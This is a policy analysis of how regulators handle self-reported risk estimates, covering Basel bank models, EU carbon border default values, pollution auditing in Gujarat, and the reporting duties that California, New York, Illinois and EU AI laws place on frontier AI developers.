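A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. Riskier loans require more capital. Regulators had let many large banks measure the risk with their own models, and because capital is expensive, the banks had a reason to prefer low estimates. In the advanced version of this system, a bank estimated both the probability that a borrower would default and the resulting loss. In the simpler foundation version, it estimated only the probability, and the regulator supplied the loss figure.

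In December 2017 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, restricted these models. It limited the most advanced ones for portfolios with few defaults (Basel Committee, 2017). Shearman & Sterling's *Basel III Finally Finalized* lists the exposures for which banks can no longer use the advanced version: large and mid-sized companies, banks and other financial institutions, and shares. The new rules also set minimum values for the models' inputs. Forvis Mazars' *The Basel Committee finalises the Basel III agreements* gives the minimum probability of default as 0.05%.

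| What the bank is exposed to | What it may still estimate itself |
|---|---|
| Large and mid-sized companies, other banks | The probability of default, but never below 0.05% |
| Companies in groups with revenue under €500 million | All the main inputs, subject to minimum values |
| Households and other retail customers | All the main inputs, subject to minimum values |
| Shares | Nothing; a standard formula applies |
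| Governments | As before |
| Operational risk | Nothing; a standard formula applies |

Operational risk is the risk of loss from things like fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. A bank's worst operational losses are rare and very different from one another, so its own history is of little use in predicting the next one. The Committee replaced banks' models with a single formula based on the size of the bank's business and, in most versions, its past losses.

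The minimum of 0.05% is fairly lenient. A bank would need about 6,000 independent borrowers and no defaults to support a figure that low with the zero-failure bound. Every estimate in Pluto and Tasche's table is above the minimum, so it matters mostly to banks with more optimistic methods. With a minimum in place, the regulator also avoids arguing about whether the right figure is 0.01% or 0.03% when nobody has enough data to tell.

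According to Third World Network, the Committee's reasons were that the models were too complex, outsiders couldn't compare results between banks, and some kinds of lending were hard to model reliably. The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017) adds that many people had lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios at the height of the financial crisis, and that a main aim is to reduce excessive variation in banks' risk calculations. Researchers have also found bias in some banks' own estimates.

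Banks objected mainly that standard formulas are less sensitive to risk. A careful lender may have to hold as much capital as a careless one, which weakens its reason to be careful and may push it towards riskier loans with the same capital requirement. Banks also argued that some of the variation was real, because they lend to different borrowers. Both arguments are fair where a bank has thousands of defaults to learn from, and the Committee let banks keep modelling household loans. The arguments are much weaker for loans that almost never default, because an outsider can't tell a skilful lender from an optimistic one.

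The Committee didn't apply its own reasoning to government debt. Governments are among the borrowers that default least often, and Pluto and Tasche gave them as an example of the problem. According to BBVA Research's *Watch Basel IV* (2017), nearly three years of talks on government debt ended without agreement because most members didn't want to change the rules.

### Defaults that cost more than measuring

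A default value can replace an estimate altogether, whereas a minimum input only corrects one that looks too low. If the default is high enough, companies have a reason to measure. The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) works partly on this principle. Since January 1, 2026, it has charged importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser and some other goods for the greenhouse gases released in making those goods abroad. The charge is meant to give imports a carbon price similar to that of goods made in the EU.

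Mondaq's *Operationalisation And Simplification Of The EU CBAM* explains that an importer can report those emissions using either the factory's actual figure, which an independent verifier must check, or a default from 2,400 pages of tables. The default is the average for that product in the exporting country, plus a mark-up. If the EU has no reliable data for the country, it uses the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions per tonne.

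The mark-up on CBAM default values is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028, according to O'Melveny's *How the EU's New Default Emissions Values Under CBAM Impact US Exporters* (2026). Fertilisers get only 1%, to limit price rises, according to S&P Global's *Fertilizer goods gain lower markups to default values, to curb price increases* (2025). Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2025), which reproduces the European Commission's reasons, explains that the mark-up is meant to cover factories that are dirtier than their country's average. The Commission had too little good data on how much foreign factories vary, so it based the mark-up on the variation among European ones. It phased the mark-up in partly because there might not be enough verifiers in the first years.

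If a manufacturer claims not to know which country its steel came from, the rules assign the steel the default of the country with the highest emissions for that product. A manufacturer that buys from a country with a high default therefore can't get a lower one by claiming not to know the steel's origin.

In an invented example, a country's steel averages 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, and the default is 2.75 tonnes in 2026 and 3.25 in 2028. The first official carbon price, for early 2026, was €75.36 per tonne, according to Flexport's *2026 CBAM Update* (2026). The table shows how much more an importer would pay per tonne of steel by using the default instead of the factory's real figure. It holds the carbon price constant and leaves out verification costs and the discount for free permits that EU producers still receive.

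| Factory's real emissions (tonnes per tonne of steel) | Extra cost of the default in 2026 | Extra cost of the default in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (clean) | €56.52 | €94.20 |
| 2.5 (average) | €18.84 | €56.52 |
| 3.5 (dirty) | −€56.52 | −€18.84 |

The clean factory's customers have a strong reason to ask for verified data, and even the average factory's customers would save money with it. SteelOrbis' *Jerónimo Casas* (2026) reports a talk by Casas, of the testing company SGS, who described verified data as the cheapest option for importers and relying only on defaults as the most expensive. He advised importers to include a requirement to supply verified data in their contracts.

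Verification has a fixed cost, however, including at least one visit to the factory, so it isn't worthwhile for small shipments. Neder (2026) estimated in *A guide to the EU CBAM* that a Chinese exporter of flat steel might do better with the defaults if it sends less than 550 tonnes to the EU in 2026. By 2034, when the charge will be higher, the break-even point falls to 350 tonnes. This is reasonable, because the EU gains little from inspecting a foreign factory that ships so little steel.

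Nobody yet knows how well the incentive works. Importers won't start buying certificates for their 2026 emissions until February 2027, so there is no full year of declarations to show how many chose to measure.

### The case against cautious defaults

In June 2026, the European Association of Automotive Suppliers complained that such defaults overstate emissions, according to SteelOrbis' *European automotive suppliers call on EU to address CBAM implementation challenges* (2026). The association said that defaults often don't reflect investments in cleaner production, and that its members have little power to make distant suppliers hand over data. It feared that new Chinese rules on supply-chain security could block the data altogether. For a company that can't get the data, a higher mark-up only increases the charge. The default encourages measurement only if the company paying the charge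 can measure the emissions or put pressure on someone who can.

Defaults are partly meant to overstate emissions, though. A default equal to the average for all factories would be too low for those that use it, because cleaner factories would report measured emissions instead. Suppose that factories in the example are spread evenly between 1.5 and 3.5 tonnes and that measuring is free. With the 2026 default of 2.75, the dirtiest 37.5% of factories use the default, and their real emissions average 3.125. With the 2028 default of 3.25, only 12.5% use it, and they average 3.375. Even a default 30% above the national average therefore understates the emissions of the factories that use it by an average of 0.125 tonnes. This is the same unravelling as in Grossman's apple boxes, except that the regulator decides what to assume about companies that don't report measurements, and may assume too little.

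The EU has raised some defaults for a related reason. When it had more than 30 reported figures for a product from one country, it could replace the default with the 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of those figures exceed. EUROMETAL's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic* reports that the EU did so only if this raised the default and the country had more than 3% of imports. The revision favoured steelmakers, who had called the original values too low, over importers, who had called them too high.

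Broad defaults can also hide differences. Britain's carbon border charge begins on January 1, 2027, and for its first two years will use a single default per product for every country, plus 10% for everything except fertilisers, according to SteelOrbis' *UK publishes illustrative CBAM rate and default emissions values* (2026). The Climate Leadership Council's *Global Default Values under the UK CBAM* cites an estimate by UK Steel, an industry body, that under such a default the charge on the dirtiest Chinese steel could be 86% lower than if it were based on the steel's real emissions. The figure should be treated with some caution because UK Steel's members compete with that steel, but the mechanism is the one in the bottom row of the table. Britain plans to switch to separate defaults for each country in 2029.

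Finer defaults need more data and leave more room for mistakes. In SteelOrbis' *Gerber Steel warns EU of serious errors in CBAM default values*, a steel company complained that Taiwan's values seemed to be copied from other countries, although Taiwan makes much of its stainless steel in electric furnaces. In July 2026 the Commission corrected several of Taiwan's values and filled in missing entries for Albania, Zambia and other countries. It blamed copying errors made while rushing to meet the January deadline, according to Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2026). Where an entry was missing, importers had faced a fallback value at least as high as the correct one. The corrections apply retroactively, which matters when a default costs companies money.

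Companies can avoid a cautious default by reporting an implausibly low figure. In EUROMETAL's *EU steel imports ex-Asia risk failed CBAM verifications*, a German distributor described competitors showing off verification reports for Asian steel with little or no carbon charge. A source at a European mill said that some Chinese figures had become "fantasy", since no blast furnace could achieve them. Both have a commercial interest in saying so, but the incentive to under-report is real, because each increase in the default raises the reward for a false low figure. A mark-up on the default therefore requires competent verifiers.

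Even an accurate figure can mislead, because a company with one clean factory and several dirty ones can send the clean factory's steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere without cutting its emissions. On December 1, 2026, EU negotiators agreed on measures against this practice, known as resource shuffling. Importers who can't show that they aren't circumventing the rules will have to use the defaults, according to SteelOrbis' *EUROFER welcomes stronger CBAM rules but warns of insufficient downstream coverage*. Shah and Meijer's *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reported that the Council and Parliament must still formally adopt the deal. Sandbag's *Strengthening the CBAM by default* (2025) had suggested dropping actual data and using only defaults, which would close this loophole and several others but would also end the reward for running a cleaner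 factory than one's neighbours.

The case for a cautious default is strong when companies can measure the quantity at a reasonable price and someone competent can check the result. Steel mostly meets those conditions. Dangerous capabilities meet them only in part, because a developer can run more trials but can't easily show that its proxy tests match a real attack. A default for AI would probably be a risk class with safeguards attached, and some developers already assign a model to a higher class as a precaution when they can't rule a capability out. If the default is the highest class, no model can be worse than the default, so a developer gains nothing by leaving a dangerous model untested. But if no affordable test can move a harmless model out of that class, its developer has little reason to test either. A regulator could preserve the incentive to test by relaxing one safeguard at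 a time as the evidence improves.

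## How accurate self-reported estimates proved when someone checked

A regulator who relaxes safeguards as a company's evidence improves has to decide how far to trust that evidence. In several industries, someone later measured what companies had estimated, and many of the estimates were badly wrong, usually in the company's favor. Researchers tend to check figures they already doubt, so these cases can't show how often self-reports are wrong overall. They are more useful for explaining why reports go wrong, because honest mistakes and self-serving ones produce different patterns in the figures.

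### Toxic releases

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air releases that factories report on Form R with readings from EPA's outdoor air monitors. Factories had reported large drops in emissions, but chemical concentrations at the monitors didn't always fall by a similar amount.

Air monitor readings are only a loose check on factories' reported estimates. A monitor also picks up chemicals from traffic, businesses too small to report and places upwind, so readings can stay high even after a factory cuts its emissions. If several factories share a monitor, its readings can't show which factory's estimate was wrong.

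De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at first digits. Under Benford's law, which many large collections of numbers follow, the share of numbers beginning with the digit *d* is roughly log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. People who make up numbers tend to use the higher digits too often. Where a chemical's monitored concentrations followed a similar falling pattern, the factories' figures should have done so too, and a departure would suggest guessing.

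A Benford's law test can catch invented numbers but not calculations made in good faith with a bad emission factor. If every factory used a leak rate that was a third of the true value, all the figures would shrink in the same proportion and still fit Benford's pattern.

Some mistakes made factories look worse than they were. AMSA, an association of American sewerage agencies, compared factories' reports with the agencies' own monitoring of industrial wastewater. It found that factories often reported acid as a release when they had used it up neutralizing their wastewater. Under EPA's rules, they should have reported zero as long as the treatment brought the water to a pH of at least 6. Factories had no obvious reason to overreport, so they probably misread the instructions. An enforcement drive in Minnesota found many other companies that hadn't filed at all, but they were mostly smaller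 polluters, so the totals hardly changed.

EPA checks some reports itself by calling facilities with unusual figures. It looks for the biggest changes since the previous year, the biggest releases, and low or zero air releases of chemicals that evaporate easily. This is a sensible way to find typing errors and implausible zeros, but it would probably miss a medium-sized factory that understates its leaks by a third every year.

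When nobody has measured a release directly, the figure used to check an estimate may itself be a calculation. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe using a mass balance as the reference value, which is again subject to small errors in a plant's records.

### Methane from oil and gas

EPA calculates much of its national methane inventory with emission factors and uses companies' own reports only for some of the inputs. Aircraft with methane sensors can now test the result for a whole region. Fifteen aerial campaigns made about a million measurements of individual sites in six regions that produce 52% of US onshore oil and 29% of US gas. Estimated losses ranged from 0.75% of gas production in one gas-rich region to 9.63% in a rapidly expanding oil region. The surveys have repeatedly found large emissions that are missing from official estimates.

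The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), which campaigns for tighter methane rules, made its own measurements and put US oil and gas emissions at more than four times EPA's estimate. It excluded other sources, such as coal mines in Appalachia, and found losses from under 1% of gas production in some basins to nearly 8% in others. EDF has an interest in a high number, but it reports that its results are consistent with independent work from the ground, air and satellites.

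An error of that size can arise without deliberate misreporting, because averages from small samples are unreliable when a few sites produce most of the emissions. In an invented example, 99 of every 100 sites leak one tonne of methane a year and one leaks 300 tonnes, so the average is 3.99 tonnes. An engineer who measures 50 sites at random has a 60% chance of missing all the big leaks. If that happens, the engineer will publish an emission factor of one tonne per site, and the companies that use it will together report about a quarter of their actual emissions.

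The aerial figures have their own weaknesses. Aircraft measure a site only briefly, while leaks start and stop, and researchers have to use simulations to estimate leaks too small for the sensors to detect. A regional total also doesn't show whether any particular company reported accurately.

### Bank models that supervisors had approved

Loans allow a much clearer test, because a year after estimating a borrower's probability of default, the bank knows whether the borrower defaulted. One borrower's outcome is weak evidence, but if the estimates are accurate, the share of defaults across thousands of loans should be close to the average estimate.

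In Germany, these estimates also came with much of the documentation and supervision that people hope stated derivations will bring. From 2007, a bank that wanted to set its capital with its own model first had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model was suitable for measuring risk. Supervisors examined each model before approving it. The bank then had to validate the model every year and adjust it if the estimates didn't fit the actual defaults.

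Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested banks' own risk estimates using the German central bank's records of loans of €1.5 million or more. Of the 1,603 banks in the records, 45 had chosen to use their own models. Supervisors approved these models one portfolio at a time over several years, so a bank often had some portfolios approved and others still waiting. The bank reported a probability of default for borrowers in both groups, but only the figures for approved portfolios affected how much capital it had to hold.

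For approved portfolios, banks reported an average default probability of 1.8% between 2008 and 2012, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of the loans defaulted each year. The estimates were too low in all five years, through both a recession and a recovery. For waiting portfolios, where nothing depended on the estimates, the same banks' figures were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

Loans in approved portfolios might have differed from those awaiting approval in some way that the models did not account for. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at firms that borrowed from two banks at once, with one loan in an approved portfolio and the other in a portfolio still awaiting approval. Both banks were estimating the probability that the same firm would default, but the estimates in approved portfolios were 22% to 29% lower.

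The size of the error also varied with how much capital a low estimate saved. The capital requirement rises steeply at low levels of risk and then flattens out, so slightly lowering the estimate for a very safe borrower saves a lot of capital. The table divides the loans in approved portfolios into four groups of equal size. The last two columns show the capital required for €100 of unsecured lending.

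| Reported probability of default | Actual defaults, as a multiple of those predicted | Capital using reported figures | Capital using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

A rough calculation suggests that using the actual default rates would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The Basel Committee later set a minimum default probability of 0.05%, which would have changed little for the safest group because its reported average was already 0.06%.

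A large ratio in the top row could result from honest error. Where defaults are rare, a poor model can easily be wrong by a large multiple, and sorting loans by their estimates puts the accidentally low ones in the first group. Comparing banks with different capital levels avoids that problem. For the same firm in the same year, banks with less capital to spare reported lower probabilities of default.

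The interest rates are the most awkward evidence for the banks. Loans in approved portfolios carried an average rate of 8.8%, against 7.9% for the waiting ones, and the gap remained when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same firm in the same year. If the banks had believed their own low estimates, they would have had little reason to charge more. (The researchers had to work the rates out from other records and could do so for only a small share of the loans.)

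### How the bias got past the supervisors

The approved models ranked borrowers by default risk more accurately than the models still awaiting approval. A supervisor who tested only that ranking would have had good reason to approve a model whose estimates were too low overall.

The bias was concentrated in new loans, so banks hadn't simply cut their estimates when a portfolio won approval, which a supervisor might have noticed. Banks underestimated defaults on loans issued in the year after the reform by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and one point more in 2010, than on loans issued in the year before. This difference didn't appear in portfolios still awaiting approval. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left out unfavorable information that requires judgement, such as doubts about a firm's managers. That would lower the model's estimates without any change to the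 model itself.

Supervisors also could not easily see the pattern, because they checked hundreds of models one at a time and each had too few defaults for them to be sure that anything was wrong. They didn't see the interest rates on individual loans.

The low estimates may have a more innocent explanation. Suppose several honest banks estimate a firm's risk, and the most optimistic one wins the loan by offering the best terms. Only its estimate goes into the records, so the recorded estimates will be too low even if the banks were right on average. Behn and colleagues couldn't rule this out as part of the explanation. But a bank that won loans this way should have charged less, and these loans cost more.

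Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, looked for bias in banks' risk estimates without waiting for defaults. Several banks often share one large loan, and American regulators collect each bank's estimate of the borrower's risk. The study used reports from 15 very large banks between 2010 and 2013, and compared each bank's estimates with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it.

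Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of the probability of default, about 0.07 points lower for each percentage point less in their main capital ratio. A low estimate makes the ratio look better, so if the estimates were driving the ratios, banks with lower estimates would have had higher ratios. The relationship also held within individual banks over time, which is evidence against the explanation that some banks are always more relaxed about risk. It was stronger for estimates about private companies, which outsiders know less about. Plosser and Santos point out that incompetence would explain inaccurate estimates but not a consistent bias in one direction.

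The median could itself be wrong, however. If all 15 banks had understated a borrower's risk by half, this method would not have detected it. Plosser and Santos say they measured bias relative to other banks, not accuracy in predicting defaults.

The two research teams also expected the most bias in different places. Behn's team expected it among the safest borrowers, where a small change in the estimate saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos expected it among riskier borrowers, where a bank needs a bigger change to save the same amount. Both teams found what they expected, and both findings may be correct, since one study measured errors against defaults and the other measured how closely estimates tracked a bank's capital. But each finding is weaker evidence for a theory about incentives that fits either pattern. The comparisons between approved and waiting loans, and between the same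 bank's estimates at different times, are better evidence.

Documentation and official approval didn't prevent bias in either country. Their main benefit was a record of what each bank had estimated and when, which let researchers detect the bias later.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

If a company's own estimate is suspect, a regulator can make the company hire an auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat has done this since 1996. Plants in certain highly polluting industries must pay a private firm to visit three times a year, measure their pollution and report to the state's pollution board. The safeguards were good on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

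Each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at the textile plants that made up most of the sample. Some auditors presumably made up for the low fee by skipping measurements and inventing the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment on all 473 plants subject to these audits in two regions. About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers and the pollution board changed four things:

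1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

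Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the plants that had carried on as before. For airborne particles such as soot, the auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the repeat visits found 59% over it. The auditors had placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% were in that range.

Pollution varies from day to day, so some difference between two visits is normal, but chance could not have put so many readings just below the limit. The repeat readings did not bunch there, as they would have if plants had been aiming for that range to save money on pollution controls.

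Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut this false reporting by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants that expected honest reports also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which makes sense because the board kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations. The reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, according to a tentative estimate.

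The reforms didn't end false reporting. Under the new rules, auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the particle limit, while repeat visits put 14% there. The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution in that group jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which hints that the fourth change mattered, although something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have made much difference, since auditors could have kept the extra money or passed it back to their clients. They also warn that the people doing the rechecks might begin to collude with the auditors if the scheme lasted longer.

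In January 2015, Gujarat adopted a revised scheme with randomly assigned auditors, fixed fees and rechecks, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. 3ie, which funds evaluations of public programs, helped pay for this one.

### Telling mistakes from motives

Errors can run consistently in one direction without bad faith. A shared emission factor can make an entire industry underreport methane, and many of the people using it may not know. An error that grows with the reward is stronger evidence of bad faith. The German banks estimated the same probability differently depending on whether it affected their capital, and the Gujarat auditors used the same equipment under two pay systems. A poor method would have given poor results in both settings.

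Figures that cluster just below a limit also suggest a motive, though not necessarily a plan to hide pollution. The Gujarat auditors also reported figures just below the limit for some very clean plants, which made those plants look dirtier than they were. An auditor who never took a measurement still had to report a figure, and one slightly under the limit was unlikely to attract questions. An auditor could therefore report the same figure either to save the cost of measuring or to please the client.

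Motives can also affect which honest mistakes get corrected. A factory has a strong reason to correct its form if it discovers that it has overstated its releases by counting neutralized acid, but much less reason to look for a better leak factor if it discovers that the current one is too low. Over the years, even a company that never invents a figure may end up with errors that mostly favor it.

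The right remedy depends on why the estimates were wrong. Clearer instructions would fix the acid problem, and measuring more sites would improve a methane factor. Neither would have helped much in Gujarat, where the auditors knew how to measure pollution and the problem was who hired and paid them.

### How far this applies to AI models

AI developers have some of the same reasons to favour a convenient answer, since a bad result may mean delaying a product or adding costly safeguards. The German banks' experience suggests that a careful methodology, even an officially approved one, won't remove that incentive.

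In all of these cases, someone could eventually measure the true value, at least roughly, by counting the borrowers who defaulted or putting an instrument in a chimney. The biggest difference is that no similar measurement can check a developer's claim that its model would not help a novice make a biological weapon. If no attack happens, the model may be harmless, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. An estimate nine times too low, like those for the safest German borrowers, could go unnoticed indefinitely.

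Checking the estimates took time, even where it was possible. The researchers in Germany needed several years of data on defaults, but developers replace their models every few months. A model's abilities can also change after the report, as users find better prompts or connect it to new tools, so a later test may not measure what the developer assessed.

Benchmark scores are easier to check, because an outsider with the right access can repeat the test, as the engineering colleges repeated the auditors' readings. To check the conclusions a developer draws from the scores, several evaluators could assess the same model separately, as several banks assessed the same borrower. If evaluators the developer pays consistently report less danger than the others, that would be a reason for suspicion, even though nobody knows the true level. The comparison won't reveal a mistake about how attackers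 work if all the evaluators make it.

The interest rates suggest that a regulator could also compare what a company reports with what it does when its own money is at stake. A developer might report that its model gives little help with laboratory work while selling it to drug companies for that purpose. Both claims could be true, since an expert may benefit from advice that a novice can't use, but the regulator would be right to ask the developer to reconcile them.

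Misreporting will be harder to detect statistically in AI. Behn and colleagues had nearly 238,000 yearly observations of loans in approved portfolios, and the Gujarat experiment had 473 plants, but only a few companies develop the most capable AI models. A regulator therefore can't expect to spot a suspicious cluster of results just below a threshold and will mostly have to recheck individual reports. It also can't assume that every error will make a model look safer. A factory has no commercial reason to exaggerate its leaks, but an AI developer may want investors to think its model is more capable than it is.

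## What AI laws require developers to report, and when an estimate counts as false

Laws passed in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require large AI developers to report on the catastrophic risks of their models, or soon will. Only the EU's law directly requires developers to test for those risks. The American laws rely more on a ban on false statements, so it matters what makes an estimate false when nobody can check it.

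### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the law's duties concerning dangerous capabilities apply only to large frontier developers.

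Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. It also sets no probability at which a risk becomes material, so two developers could both estimate the chance of a disaster at one in 1,000 and only one of them report a catastrophic risk.

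A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report need only cover basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. It can include all this in an ordinary model report.

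SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds and assesses models against them. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test, so what a developer has to test depends largely on its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run an automated biology exam on every new model and a trial with novices "where appropriate". It would break the law by skipping the exam, but probably not by never running the trial. A developer can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

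Polinsky and Shavell's work on product risks suggests that a duty to disclose can discourage testing unless companies also have a duty to test. SB 53 falls between having a duty to test and having none, because it enforces the tests that a developer has promised. This gives cautious developers a reason to promise few tests. But the big developers had published frameworks before the law passed, so anyone can see if they cut them back.

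SB 53 doesn't require developers to explain how they got from test scores to their conclusions either, so a summary of results could be quite short and leave this out. The California Legislature declared that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but the statute has no standard form and only encourages developers to follow industry best practice in these disclosures. Outside evaluation is optional, since a developer can lawfully report that outsiders took no part.

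Large developers also use their most advanced models internally, sometimes before release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The public can't request these summaries.

### New York and Illinois

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The rewritten *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, from the New York State Senate, copies much of SB 53 word for word, including what the transparency report must contain. Earlier drafts required a third-party audit, but the final law doesn't, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After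 Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Under New York's law, a developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, which might rule out the vaguest promises. Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office has to agree to any unusual schedule for the internal-use summaries, and it may consider adding reporting requirements by regulation. This power could be the most useful part of the law. For example, the office could introduce a form listing the main dangerous capabilities, on which developers must state whether they tested for each one and, if not, why not. California's legislators would probably have to amend SB 53 to require the same disclosures.

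The newest state law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as largely a copy of the other two, with the big addition of an annual independent audit. Each large developer must hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028, which no other American law requires. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law.

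The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before the reforms there. The auditor has to determine whether the developer substantially complied with the law, not whether its risk estimate is right. If a developer promised a biology exam, for example, the auditor can look for evidence that the exam took place, but doesn't have to agree with the developer's conclusion that the model was low risk. The law requires the auditor to describe the audit's methodology and the information behind it, but doesn't require as much from the developer for the risk estimate.

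### The EU's law and its voluntary code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with weapons and large cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

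The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties. A voluntary code of practice supplies it, and the relevant part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer that doesn't sign the code must still meet the duties in the Act and show that it has another adequate way of doing so. The experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

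The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act, not the code. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation and a maximum of $3 million for later ones.

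A developer that signs the code must give the AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the market. It can black out only what national security law requires. The report can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, but the developer must then send an interim version at once. The interim version must give the developer's reasons for going ahead, but may leave out the test results behind them.

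Measure 3.4 requires the developer to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk. The estimate may be numerical or verbal, such as "moderate" or "probability: unlikely, impact: high". Allowing verbal estimates is realistic because nobody has the data to support a figure like 0.3%. But readers can learn or verify little from such an estimate alone, since two developers can both write "moderate" and mean quite different things.

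Measure 4.1 requires the developer to sort risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the developer must add a safety margin in case testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities, the model improves after the assessment, or users get round the safeguards.

Suppose a developer sets a tier at a 30-point improvement in novices' success on a laboratory simulation, and its trial finds an improvement of 18 points. After the developer released its previous model, outsiders with better prompts got 9 points more than its own testers had. Adding 9 gives 27, which is below the tier. But if the developer also allows 5 points for new tools that users might connect to the model, the total is 32, which is above it. The code doesn't set the size of the margin, so whether the model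 reaches the tier depends on the developer's judgement.

The code lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the things the margin should take into account. This is unusual and sensible. If German banks had been required to correct their default estimates for their own past errors, they would have had to raise those estimates after a year or two. But a developer can make such a correction only where someone has later tested its earlier models more thoroughly.

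Measure 7.2 comes close to requiring a stated derivation. The developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the margins it used, and must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions that would undo the justification. For instance, a developer might argue that its model is safe to release because the model can't troubleshoot a certain laboratory technique and only approved customers can retrain it. The developer would then have to list conditions such as the arrival of a simpler technique and the theft of the model's weights. If either happens, Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update its report. With a few exceptions, it must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

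One of the estimates the code requires should become checkable over time. Developers must forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and state their assumptions and uncertainties. They may give a range of dates. After a few years, the AI Office could compare the forecasts with what happened, much as Behn and colleagues compared banks' estimates with actual defaults.

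Measure 7.3 covers much of the evidence on the STREAM checklist. The developer must report all the test results that matter for understanding a risk, how it ran and scored the tests, what it did to get the model's best performance, and how people did on the same tasks, where that comparison makes sense. It must also describe the access and resources its testers had, so readers should be able to see when an evaluation lasted only two days.

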